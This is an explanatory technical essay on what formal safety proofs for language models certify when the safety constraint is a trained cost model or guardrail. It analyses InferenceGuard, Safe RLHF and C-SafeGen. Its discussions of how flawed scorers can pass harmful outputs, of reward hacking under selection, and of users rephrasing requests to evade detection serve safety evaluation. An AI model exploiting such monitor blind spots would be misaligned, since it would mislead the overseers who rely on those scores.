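# What formal safety guarantees certify when the safety specification is a learned model

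## How a trained harm score becomes the constraint in a safety proof

A formal safety guarantee for a language model is a proof that, under stated assumptions, some measure of harm in the model's outputs stays within a limit. Such proofs come from control engineering and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward and penalty), where the limit is often easy to write down. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied simulated legged robots, and each time step scored one if the robot moved faster than a set speed and zero otherwise. Nobody has such a rule for text, because whether a paragraph about medicines helps a patient or a poisoner depends on meaning and circumstance. Researchers therefore train a second model to score text for harm, and they write the proof about that score.

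A scorer is called a cost model if it returns a number and a guardrail if it returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. In both cases, "safe" in the theorem means that a trained model gave the output a low enough score. Most of the difficulty arises because that score can differ from the harm people care about.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts those numbers into probabilities. A decoding algorithm picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until a special end token appears. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

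$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. The base distribution is the distribution of answers before any intervention, and a safety claim about a language model is usually about a distribution of this kind rather than a single text.

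Developers can steer a model's decoding without retraining it, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning. Some methods act on every token, using a classifier or reward model to score the likeliest continuations and then raising or lowering their probabilities accordingly. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers and releases the one with the best score. Rejection sampling draws answers until one passes a test, though Welleck and colleagues point out that the loop is not guaranteed to end. Search methods extend several partial answers in parallel, score them every few tokens and continue only the highest-scoring ones.

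The answers that users see then come from a distribution tilted towards whatever the scorer rates well, so the scorer is applied to a different distribution from the one it was trained on. For best-of-N, the size of this tilt is bounded. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.2 for two samples and 3.6 for a hundred.

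### Training the cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for training cost models that later work has reused. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, applies it to models that handle images as well as text. In the original method, crowdworkers first label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 listed categories of harm. The workers then rank pairs of answers to the same prompt by harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. Each training example for the cost model contains a prompt, a more harmful answer a, a less harmful answer b, and two signs, s_a and s_b, which are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Both answers can have the same sign.

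Training adjusts the cost model ĉ so as to make the following loss small on average over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\hat c(a)-\hat c(b)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_a\,\hat c(a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_b\,\hat c(b)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term, the comparison term, is small when the more harmful answer scores well above the less harmful one. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The two sign terms are small when each score has the same sign as its label.

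Suppose that answer a is harmful, answer b is harmless, and the model scores them 2 and −1. The three loss terms are then about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. If both scores rise by 5, to 7 and 4, the comparison term stays the same because the gap is still 3, but the sign term for b rises to about 4 because a harmless answer now has a positive score. The sign labels therefore fix the zero point. Dai and colleagues explain them as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is exactly zero. Harmful answers should score above zero and safe answers below it. Negative scores cause no problem in training, but they become awkward when scores are added up along an answer, because a harmless passage can lower the running total.

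Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, omit the sign terms and train on comparisons alone, but still treat zero as the line beyond which an answer counts as harmful. As the example shows, comparisons cannot determine where that line falls, so a bound of the form "the average cost is below zero" has no fixed meaning in terms of the annotators' verdicts.

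*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes training cost models on comparisons. When two answers are both harmless, one must still be labelled more harmful, and training raises its score. In two examples from the paper, a cost model trained on both comparisons and safe/unsafe labels gives safe answers scores of 0.80 and 0.70, which classifies them as unsafe. A model trained only on safe/unsafe labels gives them 0.05 and 0.35 and classifies both as safe. Two examples are little evidence of how often this happens, and there was a reason to include comparisons. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost signal for fine-tuning, harmlessness improved much less. The cost model that gives the best training signal may not give the best threshold for a proof.

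### The constrained decision problem

A proof about decoding must first state decoding as a mathematical problem, usually a constrained Markov decision process. In such a process, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, each of which has a task cost and a safety cost. The agent's goal is to minimize the task cost while keeping the safety cost within a limit.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, fit text generation into this frame for InferenceGuard, their decoding method. The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Nothing about the transition is uncertain, because choosing a token simply appends it. The task cost is zero until the answer ends, and then equals the negative of a helpfulness score. The safety cost applies to partial answers too, so that the decoder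 can abandon a bad one early. With π for the rule that chooses tokens, the problem reads:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{task}}(s_t,y_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{safety}}(s_t,y_t)\Big] \le d$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later tokens less weight. The budget d is the total safety cost an answer may accumulate and still count as safe.

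In the formal setup, C_safety can be anything. Ji and colleagues mention human feedback and external checkers as possible sources, but their experiments use the cost model of Dai and colleagues. The constraint is then a trained harm score, ĉ, and any result proved from it is a result about ĉ.

The substitution also requires the cost model to score partial answers during decoding, although it was trained on annotators' judgments of complete ones. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) reports that reward models trained on complete answers score partial ones inaccurately, and that these errors misdirect guided search. Any cost model trained the same way could have the same problem.

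### Three ways to stay within a budget

The constraint above limits an average. One can instead limit how often an output exceeds the budget, or rule out any excess. An example from Tetteh and Fleming separates the three. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten, and the budget is 25. (For text, read "answers" for "episodes".)

| Constraint on total cost C | Formal statement | In the example |
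|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Holds: the mean is 10 |
| High probability | P(C ≤ 25) ≥ 1 − α | Holds for α = 0.10, fails for α = 0.05 |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Fails: one episode in ten costs four times the budget |

"Almost surely" means "with probability one". A policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint also satisfies the other two, but satisfying those two does not guarantee the almost-sure constraint. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that if a nonnegative cost has a mean of at most μ, the share of cases above a higher threshold τ can still take any value below μ/τ. With a budget of 25, a mean cost of 10 is therefore compatible with nearly 40 per cent of episodes going over budget. If the mean is just under the budget, almost every episode can exceed it. For example, 96 episodes at a cost of 26 and four at zero have a mean of 24.96.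 The high-probability constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget but not by how much, so costs of 26 and 26,000 count the same.

Measurements also show the gap between the average and the worst cases. On one simulated navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming found that a standard algorithm kept its mean cost at 19, under the budget of 25, while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. These figures are for robots and do not transfer to text, but a text model's mean cost can also stay under budget while its worst outputs exceed it.

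The right constraint depends on what exceeding the limit would mean. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for the almost-sure constraint with the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. Ji and colleagues extend that paper's treatment of budgets to language models. Dai and colleagues start from the goal that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero, but they constrain the mean cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the stricter condition. The constraint on the mean is looser than it looks because the scores are signed, so very negative scores on harmless answers can offset positive scores on harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) criticises the method for giving no guarantee about its worst cases.

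### From true harm to labels to a score

All three constraints take the cost as given, but the cost is a learned score, two steps removed from true harm. True harm, written c*, is whether or how much an output is actually harmful, and nobody observes it directly. Labelled harm is the verdict human annotators reach under a written rule, and the cost model ĉ is fitted to those verdicts. Welleck and colleagues describe a similar chain for text quality in general. A reward function stands in for a user's sense of what is acceptable, which no one knows how to measure, and a learned scoring function stands in for the reward.

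Labelled harm can differ from true harm because the labelling rule is incomplete or because annotators misapply it. For instance, the framework of Dai and colleagues covers only single exchanges, so a harm that builds up over several turns of conversation is never labelled. Their annotators also had an agreement rate of just 66.53 per cent on safety. The cost model adds fitting error when it classifies an output differently from how the annotators would have. The dangerous case is a miss, where a harmful output scores as safe.

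Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of fault in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. A specification error means that the people who wrote the objective left a hazard out of it, so that neither the reward nor any cost or limit reflects it. Cost underestimation occurs when the specification includes the hazard but the predicted cost is too small. They separate the two so that nobody blames an inaccurate model for a missing objective, or assumes that predictions are accurate because the objective is complete.

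If a labelling rule lists fraud and violence but omits wrong drug doses, an answer that recommends a lethal dose is labelled safe, and a cost model that scores it low matches its labels perfectly. If the rule does list wrong doses and the score is still low, the model is underestimating the cost. More examples labelled under the same rule can reduce underestimation, but they cannot fix the omission, and a test set labelled under that rule will not reveal it. In the planning systems the survey covers, underestimation can also come from wrongly predicting what an action will lead to. With text, the next state is known exactly, so the error comes from the cost model.

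Steering makes underestimation more serious than a random sample of outputs would suggest. A search for low-cost answers finds both harmless answers and harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, and the score does not distinguish between them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) discusses the same problem for rewards, known as reward hacking, in which selection exploits flaws in the learned reward and the estimate rises while real performance does not.

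### Three questions to put to a guarantee

Wang and colleagues ask that any strong safety claim state its object, its operating conditions, its assumptions and the failures that remain possible. For guarantees about text, much of this amounts to specifying three things. The first is the quantity the theorem bounds, which could be true harm, labelled harm or the learned cost, and whether the bound applies to its mean or to its value on every output. The second is what the stated probability is taken over, which could be the outputs, the prompts or the sample of data behind the bound. The third is the set of assumptions under which the theorem holds.

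The method of Chittepu and colleagues is a good case to try them on, because its headline is easy to misread. They fine-tune a language model and then put it through a safety test on m held-out examples. The test takes the average learned cost c̄, adds an allowance for sampling error, and releases the model only if the total is at most zero:

$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \le 0$$

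Here s is the sample standard deviation of the costs, and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, the usual correction for a finite sample. If the model fails the test, the procedure returns "no solution found". The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure does not return an unsafe model.

"Unsafe" in that sentence means that the mean learned cost is above the tolerance. The guarantee bounds only the average of ĉ, so individual answers may still score far above zero. The probability is over random draws of the data. With δ = 0.1, each run of the whole procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of releasing a model whose mean learned cost is too high, which doesn't mean that 90 per cent of answers are safe. Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials at this setting, but they judged failure by the learned cost, so the trials test the statistical guarantee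 without testing whether the answers are harmful.

The theorem assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from one distribution and that their average follows a normal distribution, which is a fair approximation for large samples. It also assumes that prompts arriving after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The authors warn that this assumption can fail, since users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The theorem assumes no connection between ĉ and either labelled or true harm, and it needs none because neither quantity appears in it.

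## The almost-sure guarantee for decoding and its premises

The almost-sure constraint is the strictest of the three kinds, and Ji and colleagues prove a theorem about it for InferenceGuard. The proof depends on a technique from Sootla and colleagues, in which the decoder tracks the remaining budget and includes it in the state.

### Tracking the remaining budget

The usual way to handle a constraint is to multiply the safety cost by a weight, add it to the task cost, and adjust the weight until the average safety cost meets the limit. Sootla and colleagues tested such algorithms on a simulated double pendulum. The algorithms met the limit on average, but they favored the task and exceeded the limit from some starting positions, and favored safety from others. For a language model, the starting position is the prompt, so a decoder tuned this way could exceed the limit on some prompts.

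State augmentation gives each answer a budget of its own. The remaining budget z starts at d, and every token changes it:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \hat c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Here ĉ_t is the learned cost of the token at step t, given the text before it. The division by γ is needed because later tokens count for less, so a unit of unspent budget covers more cost at the next step than at this one. Unrolling the update gives

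$$z_t = \frac{1}{\gamma^{t}}\Big(d - \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}\,\hat c_k\Big)$$

so z_t is above zero exactly when the discounted cost so far is below the budget. Ji and colleagues then build the constraint into the task cost:

$$\tilde C^{\infty}(s_t, z_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} C_{\text{task}}(s_t, y_t) & \text{if } z_t > 0 \\ +\infty & \text{if } z_t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

What remains is an ordinary minimization with no separate constraint. An answer that uses up its budget has infinite cost, however helpful it is.

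Take a budget of 10, a discount of 0.8 and an answer of five tokens with costs 2, 2, 4, 5 and 3.

| Token | Learned cost | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | (10 − 2)/0.8 = 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | (10 − 2)/0.8 = 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | (10 − 4)/0.8 = 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 | (7.5 − 5)/0.8 = 3.125 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.125 | (3.125 − 3)/0.8 ≈ 0.16 |

The answer just passes, because its discounted costs total 9.95, although the undiscounted costs add up to 16. If the last token had cost 4 instead of 3, the remaining budget would have been about −1.1 and the whole answer would have had infinite cost. Ji and colleagues use a discount of 0.999 in their experiments. At that rate the 128th token still counts for 88 per cent as much as the first, so the budget applies to something close to the plain sum.

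The record of the remaining budget matters because the best next action can depend on it. When Sootla and colleagues removed it from the double pendulum's state but kept the penalty, the policy stayed far below the limit and did its task much worse. Its input no longer distinguished a nearly full budget from a nearly empty one. Removing the record made little difference on a simpler pendulum whose episodes all began in similar positions, because the remaining budget at any given step was similar across episodes.

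### From the latent space to the theorem

InferenceGuard's decoder chooses among partial answers using a critic, a small network trained to predict the final outcome of each. For speed, the critic takes the language model's internal state as input instead of the text. That state consists of h_t, the intermediate results stored for every token so far, and o_t, the output from which the model computes the next token's probabilities. Ji and colleagues call the space of these states the latent space and write φ for the map from text to (h_t, o_t).

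The problem can be moved into the latent space only if no relevant information is lost. Ji and colleagues define this condition as the existence of a latent cost and a latent transition rule that agree exactly with the originals on every text. Two texts with the same internal state would therefore need the same learned cost, even though a different network computes that cost. This requirement is plausibly met, since the stored results include an entry for every token.

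Theorem 1 replaces the infinite penalty with a finite number n. It assumes that the penalized task cost is bounded, nonnegative and lower semi-continuous (it never jumps upward at a limit point), and that the transitions vary continuously in a weak sense. Its first part is that the lowest achievable cost from any state, V^n, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^{n}(h,o,z) = \min_{y}\Big[\,C^{n}(h,o,z,y) + \gamma\, V^{n}(h',o',z')\Big]$$

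The lowest achievable cost from a given state is the cost of the best next token plus the discounted lowest cost from the state that token leads to. An optimal policy can therefore be found one step at a time. The theorem also establishes that V^n rises towards the infinite-penalty value as n grows, and that a policy that is optimal in the latent space is also optimal on the text, among policies that depend on the text through φ.

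Theorem 2 is the safety result. Suppose that a policy π* minimizes the infinite-penalty objective and that its expected cost is finite. Then π* solves the almost-sure problem, and in particular

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde C^{\infty}\Big] < \infty \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; P_{\pi^*}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c_t \le d\Big) = 1$$

If answers that exceed the budget had any positive probability, the infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. The expected cost is finite, so these answers have probability zero.

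This argument does not depend on π* being optimal. Any policy with finite expected cost under the infinite penalty stays within the budget almost surely, and optimality only adds that no other such policy is more helpful. The premise therefore contains nearly all of the conclusion, and the difficulty is in finding a policy that satisfies it.

### Whether any policy stays within the budget

The theorem does not apply if every possible answer to some prompt exceeds the safety budget, because every policy then has infinite cost. A language model can usually avoid this by refusing or ending the answer at once, provided the cost model scores that response within the budget. In a comment posted alongside the paper, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a high safety rate just by not answering, and say they aim for a good trade-off between safety and reward.

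The finite penalty is a smaller compromise for text than for robots. Sootla and colleagues allow random transitions, so an action can exceed the safety budget by chance, and they warn that a large finite penalty n may fail to approximate the infinite penalty in some settings. In decoding, each token choice determines the resulting text, so an optimal policy produces the answer with the lowest total cost. Let M be the largest possible task cost, T the maximum length and γ the discount factor. An answer that exceeds the budget has a total cost of at least nγ^T, and an answer within the budget has a total cost of at most M. If at least one answer is within the budget and n exceeds M/γ^T, the optimal answer is therefore within the budget too. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a maximum length of 128 tokens, n has to exceed M by only about 14 per cent.

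### Scores below zero

The theory also assumes that costs are nonnegative. Sootla and colleagues build this into their definition of a safety cost, and Ji and colleagues call it natural for language models because violations typically incur a penalty. Under this assumption, once the total cost exceeds the budget, it stays above it, so checking at the end of the answer is equivalent to checking at every token.

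The cost model in the experiments does not satisfy the premise that costs are nonnegative. Training by the method of Dai and colleagues pushes the scores of harmless answers below zero, and Ji and colleagues report negative mean costs for InferenceGuard with both base models, which would be impossible if all scores were nonnegative. Their 2025 paper and its appendix describe no step that clips or shifts negative scores. They also write in the appendix that z only decreases over time, which is true only if costs are nonnegative, and then only before the division by γ.

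The model card (a short technical description) for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* lists a negative score for each of the 28 tokens in an exchange where a user says hello and the assistant offers help. The last five scores add up to about −52. Subtracting those five from a budget of 10, without discounting, would raise it to more than 60. A later version of the model gives positive scores to the first eight tokens of the same exchange. Ji and colleagues do not say which version they used, and without that information a budget of 10 has no definite meaning.

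Negative scores let a harmless opening offset later harm. With a budget of 10 and a discount of 0.8 again, five tokens scoring −6, −4, 9, 9 and 9 change the remaining budget to 20, 30, 26.3, 21.6 and 15.7. The answer ends with more budget than it started with, despite three consecutive scores of 9. If the two negative scores were zero, the fourth token would exceed the remaining budget.

Part of Theorem 2 still holds when token costs can be negative. A finite cost still requires z to stay above zero throughout, so the signed total stays within the budget. But the final check and the running check are no longer equivalent. After costs of 4 and 9, the remaining budget is −1.9, and a third token at −5 brings it back up to 3.9. The infinite penalty rules this answer out, even though its final total is acceptable. The policy that the theorem describes might therefore miss the most helpful answer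 within the budget. The critic can make the opposite error. It is trained on whether the *final* budget is positive, so it can accept an answer that exceeded the budget along the way.

Replacing every negative score with zero would restore the premise. It would also make the constraint stricter, because harmless passages could no longer offset harmful ones, and the reported safety rates would not apply to the new constraint.

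Summing token scores can also count the same harm many times, even with clipping. The cost model processes text from left to right, so each token's score depends on everything before it, and one harmful phrase near the start can raise the score of every later token. This overcounting is greatest in long answers, which may help explain why ARGS, one of the token-by-token methods that Ji and colleagues tested, mostly produced very short answers once they added a safety penalty.

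### The search that runs

Theorem 2 is about an optimal policy, which InferenceGuard approximates by search. To generate a response of up to 128 tokens, it works in stages, each time sampling 128 continuations of 32 tokens from the base model, scoring them and keeping the best quarter. If the critic's estimated probability of finishing within the budget is above one half, the continuation's score is its predicted task cost. Otherwise, its score is the penalty n. If no continuation passes this threshold, the algorithm samples again, blocking the tokens already tried at each position. If none passes in the second round either, it proceeds with the continuations it has.

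Theorem 2 does not cover a decoder that uses that last rule. A policy that sometimes continues after exceeding the budget has infinite expected cost under the infinite penalty, so it does not satisfy the theorem's premise. The search also covers only a tiny part of the possible answers, so it may miss a safe, helpful one.

The critic is another approximation. Ji and colleagues trained it on five answers per prompt, all sampled from the unsteered base model. It therefore estimates how an answer would end if the base model continued it, whereas the Bellman equation in Theorem 1 concerns the best possible continuation. If the base model often exceeds the safety budget, the critic may reject partial answers that the search could have completed safely. It can also accept partial answers that end up unsafe, and a threshold of one half does little to prevent this.

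Some kind of lookahead is necessary because the penalized cost is the same as the ordinary task cost until the budget runs out, and by then it is too late to avoid the penalty. Ji and colleagues left budget tracking out of their comparisons with methods that choose one token at a time, because the remaining budget did not affect those methods until it was gone, and they could not recover after that.

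In double-pendulum experiments, Sootla and colleagues found fewer budget violations as they raised the penalty n from 0 to 100, but more at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute the increase to numerical problems in training, since the ordinary task costs lay between zero and one. InferenceGuard largely avoids these problems because its critic predicts the task cost and the budget outcome separately, and the search applies n only when ranking continuations.

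In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar gap. Their method subtracts a weighted learned cost from the reward and chooses the weight so that the mean cost meets a limit. They apply the theory directly to methods that choose among complete answers, but call token-by-token use a heuristic. An exact next-token rule would have to sum over every possible continuation, which is infeasible.

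### Safety rates from the constraining model

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 37,400 training examples and 3,400 test examples. They set the budget at 10 and defined the safety rate as the share of answers whose cumulative learned cost stays within that budget. The base models were Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The table gives selected results. "Weighted penalty" means the method adds a multiple of the safety cost to the task cost, and "budget tracking" means it uses the remaining budget z.

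| Base model and method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Safety rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unsteered | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500, weighted penalty | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.17% | 145 |
| Alpaca, best of 500, budget tracking | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.74% | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver, unsteered | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
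| Beaver, beam search, weighted penalty | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.35% | 64 |
| Beaver, best of 200, budget tracking | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.76% | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard works well for satisfying a constraint on the learned score. On Beaver, beam search with a weighted penalty has a much lower mean cost than InferenceGuard, but about one in eight of the beam search answers exceeds the budget.

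On Alpaca, 9 per cent of InferenceGuard's answers exceed the safety budget, or about 300 over the whole test set. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, but it shows that the algorithm is not the policy in the theorem. The perfect result on Beaver is consistent with an almost-sure guarantee but doesn't establish one. Even with no failures in 3,400 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 0.1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

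A much simpler rule would enforce the constraint on every output without a critic or a theorem about optimal policies. The decoder could add up the cost of the finished answer and, if the total exceeded the budget, release a fixed refusal known to score within it. On Alpaca, this rule would replace about 9 per cent of InferenceGuard's answers with refusals. On this view, the search mainly adds helpfulness, because it finds good answers that don't need replacing.

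All these rates come from the cost model that imposed the constraint. The appendix lists a single cost model for training the critic, steering the search and evaluating the answers. A harmful answer that this model scores as safe therefore passes the search and counts as safe in the results. The 100 per cent figure means that no test answer exceeded a cumulative score of 10, and the share of harmful answers remains unknown. Ji and colleagues print sample answers to four prompts but report no safety rate from human annotators or a second model.

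The result on Beaver calls for extra caution. PKU-Alignment describes its cost model as a component for making Beaver safer, so training had probably already pushed Beaver towards answers that cost models of this family score low. If these models systematically give low scores to some harmful answers, both the training and the search would favour those answers.

In their 2026 experiments, Chittepu and colleagues steered decoding with a cost model they had trained themselves, then evaluated answers to 1,024 prompts with two other models: a cost model from PKU-Alignment and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model that rated answers from 1 to 10. For best-of-N sampling, the PKU-Alignment model scored answers chosen without the safety penalty as highly harmful and those chosen with it as considerably less harmful, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the penalty.

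They attribute the difference to how the judges treat helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so GPT-4o-mini may have been rating overall quality twice. They therefore prefer the cost model for judging whether the constraint holds. This explanation is reasonable, but the correlations don't show which judge measures harm more accurately. The two cost models may also share errors, since their training data come from the same family of annotation projects. Whichever judge is more accurate, the size of the measured safety gain depended heavily on which one was used.

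### A cost model that returns zero

Suppose that a cost model returns zero for every token. The costs are nonnegative and bounded. The remaining budget never falls, because each update divides it by γ and subtracts nothing, so no policy ever incurs the penalty and every policy has finite expected cost. The optimal policy therefore maximizes helpfulness alone. All the premises of Theorem 2 hold, so the theorem certifies this policy as almost surely safe. An evaluation with the same cost model would give a safety rate of 100 per cent on any dataset, including one containing only instructions for poisoning people.

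Nobody would deploy such a model, but a cost model could realistically return zero for just one kind of harm, such as wrong drug doses. The theorem would then give harmful answers of that kind the same guarantee as harmless ones.

If a cost model gave every token a score of 11 against a budget of 10, no answer would fit the budget, the premise that a finite-cost policy exists would fail, and developers would notice at once that the decoder had nothing acceptable to release. A cost model that scores too low instead makes every premise easier to satisfy and raises the measured safety rate. Someone who compared two cost models by the safety rate each assigns to its own steered outputs could therefore choose the one that misses more unsafe outputs.

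The later wording of the claim reflects this dependence. Ji and colleagues first posted the paper on 3 February 2025, with an abstract that promised safe responses almost surely and did not mention the cost model. The paper later appeared in a journal as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), and the revised abstract states the guarantee with respect to "the given cost model". With this qualification, the claim is true even for the cost model that always returns zero.

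## Statistical bounds computed on a guardrail's own scores

The theorem behind InferenceGuard assumes an optimal policy, but the search used in practice only approximates one. Using a calibration sample avoids this problem. Developers run the real decoder on held-out prompts, score the outputs, and use those scores to compute a limit for future outputs. This works however the decoder approximates the optimal policy, because the statistics depend only on its outputs.

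### Conformal risk control and exchangeability

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a general recipe. A system has an adjustable setting λ, such as the strictness of a filter, and each example i has a loss L_i(λ) between 0 and B that never rises as the filter gets stricter. Given n calibration examples, the recipe picks the most lenient setting for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\Big) \le \alpha$$

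The extra B counts the next example as if it had the largest possible loss. The theorem is that the expected loss of the next example is at most α. If there are 99 calibration prompts, an unsafe answer has a loss of one, and α is 5 per cent, the filter must be strict enough to leave at most four unsafe answers among the 99.

The theorem requires the calibration examples and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same whatever order they come in. Given the n + 1 losses without their order, the next example is equally likely to have any of them, so it cannot be systematically worse than the sample. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes how this could work for attacks. A developer picks attackers at random from a pool and asks each to break the model's safeguards over a whole conversation.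 Only the conversations have to be exchangeable, so the turns within a conversation can depend on each other.

As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the expectation is taken over both the calibration sample and the next example. An unlucky calibration sample can therefore produce a filter that is too lenient. Other bounds limit the mean loss with a stated confidence, and C-SafeGen uses one of these.

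### Decoding claim by claim

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, combine a calibration bound with a new decoding algorithm. They define the risk of an answer y to a prompt x as

$$R_G(x,y) = 1 - G(\text{safe}\mid x,y)$$

where G(safe | x, y) is the guardrail's score for the category "safe".

Their decoder writes one claim at a time. A claim ends once it has reached a minimum length and the language model gives a full stop, a line break or a similar token more than a set probability. The guardrail then scores the text so far. Unless the score for "safe" exceeds the highest score for any harmful category by more than a threshold α_b, the decoder deletes the latest claim and writes it again. After too many retries, it also masks or adds noise to the language model's stored internal state so that new claims vary more.

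Kang and colleagues describe a threshold of 1 as strict enforcement and a threshold of 0 as ordinary greedy decoding, but their formula doesn't match this description. If the scores are probabilities, no two can differ by more than 1, so a threshold of 1 would reject every claim. A threshold of 0 would still reject any text for which a harmful category scores at least as high as "safe".

### A bound on the mean

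Theorem 1 takes N calibration prompts, runs the decoder on each, and averages the risks to get R̂. It then computes an upper limit r̂ in two ways and keeps the smaller. One way uses the binomial distribution. The other solves

$$h(\hat R, \hat r) = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}, \qquad h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

for the value of r̂ above R̂. The printed conclusion is that R_G(x, P_α(x)) ≤ r̂ with probability at least 1 − δ, where P_α(x) is the decoder's output for prompt x. This reads like a limit on the risk of each output.

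The proof in the appendix bounds only the mean, using Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to fall below the expected value. The stronger reading, which applies the bound to a single output, is false as well as unproved. Suppose one output in ten has a risk of one and the rest have a risk of zero. With 1,000 calibration prompts, an average of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.12. A single output exceeds it 10 per cent of the time, twice what the printed statement allows. Theorem 1 therefore belongs with the expected-cost constraints, and its confidence level refers to the draw of the calibration sample. Both inequalities also require independent examples, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

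The formula becomes simple when every calibration output has a risk of zero. Then h(0, r̂) = −ln(1 − r̂), and so

$$\hat r = 1 - \delta^{1/N} = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

for 500 prompts and 95 per cent confidence. The resulting 0.6 per cent is an upper limit on the average of one minus the guardrail's "safe" score, over prompts from the same distribution and with the same decoder settings. The 95 per cent means that at most one calibration sample in 20 would give a limit below the true average. If the average is at most 0.6 per cent, then at most 1.2 per cent of outputs can have a risk above one half.

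Both percentages describe the guardrail's scores, not the rate of harm. If 30 of the 500 outputs were harmful and the guardrail gave all of them a perfect "safe" score, the limit would still be 0.6 per cent. With 5,000 prompts and the same rate of misses, the limit would fall to 0.06 per cent, but 6 per cent of the outputs would still be harmful. A guardrail that gives every output a perfect "safe" score gets the best possible limit, just as a cost model that always returns zero satisfies the almost-sure theorem.

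### Choosing the settings

Developers usually want to try several thresholds and keep one that works. If they compute a 95 per cent bound for each and pick the setting with the lowest bound, that setting may have had a lucky sample. Theorem 2 corrects for this by dividing the permitted error δ among the settings. It certifies a setting if a test at that setting's share of δ rejects the hypothesis that the mean risk is above the target. With 20 settings and an equal split, each test is allowed an error of 0.0025. A setting with 500 zero scores then has an upper bound of 1.2 per cent instead of 0.6, but the developers can choose any certified setting, such as the fastest.

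Testing each setting separately also works when the loss doesn't fall steadily as the setting gets stricter. In C-SafeGen, a stricter threshold changes the text the decoder generates, so the risk for a particular prompt could rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the conformal method to such cases by requiring only that the chosen setting be stable when the calibration data change slightly.

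### The restricted output distribution

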